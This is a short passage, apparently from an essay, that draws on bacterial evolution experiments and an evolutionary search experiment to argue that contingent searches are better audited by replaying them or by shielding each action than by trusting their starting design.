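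*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* tested how older and recent history affect evolution in the bacterium *E. coli*. The experiment began with 16 strains made from four natural strains, each with one of three known mutations added or none. Three populations of each strain evolved for 2,000 generations in each of four environments, 192 populations in total. Both the original strain (older history) and the added mutation (recent history) affected how fitness changed, but only the added mutations had predictable effects. If software searches behave similarly, an auditor may learn more by replaying a search from a recent saved copy than by trying to predict its results from the original design.

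*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fish in extreme environments, focuses on when evolution repeats itself, since there is ample evidence that it sometimes does. In the number-labelling experiment, predictability depended on the outcome being predicted. Of the 1,000 runs, 529 ended with the same best score of 75%, so getting stuck there was fairly predictable. The chance of reaching a perfect solution was only 0.3% at the start, and in one run it rose sharply in a single generation.

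Contingency is therefore a bigger problem for a designer who relies on a safe starting candidate or well-chosen incentives than for one who checks every candidate or action. A shield that blocks a robot from entering a stairwell works the same way whichever controller the search produces. But it doesn't protect against a danger that its designer left out of the model, and in a highly contingent search, that danger may first appear only after a thousand runs without a problem.
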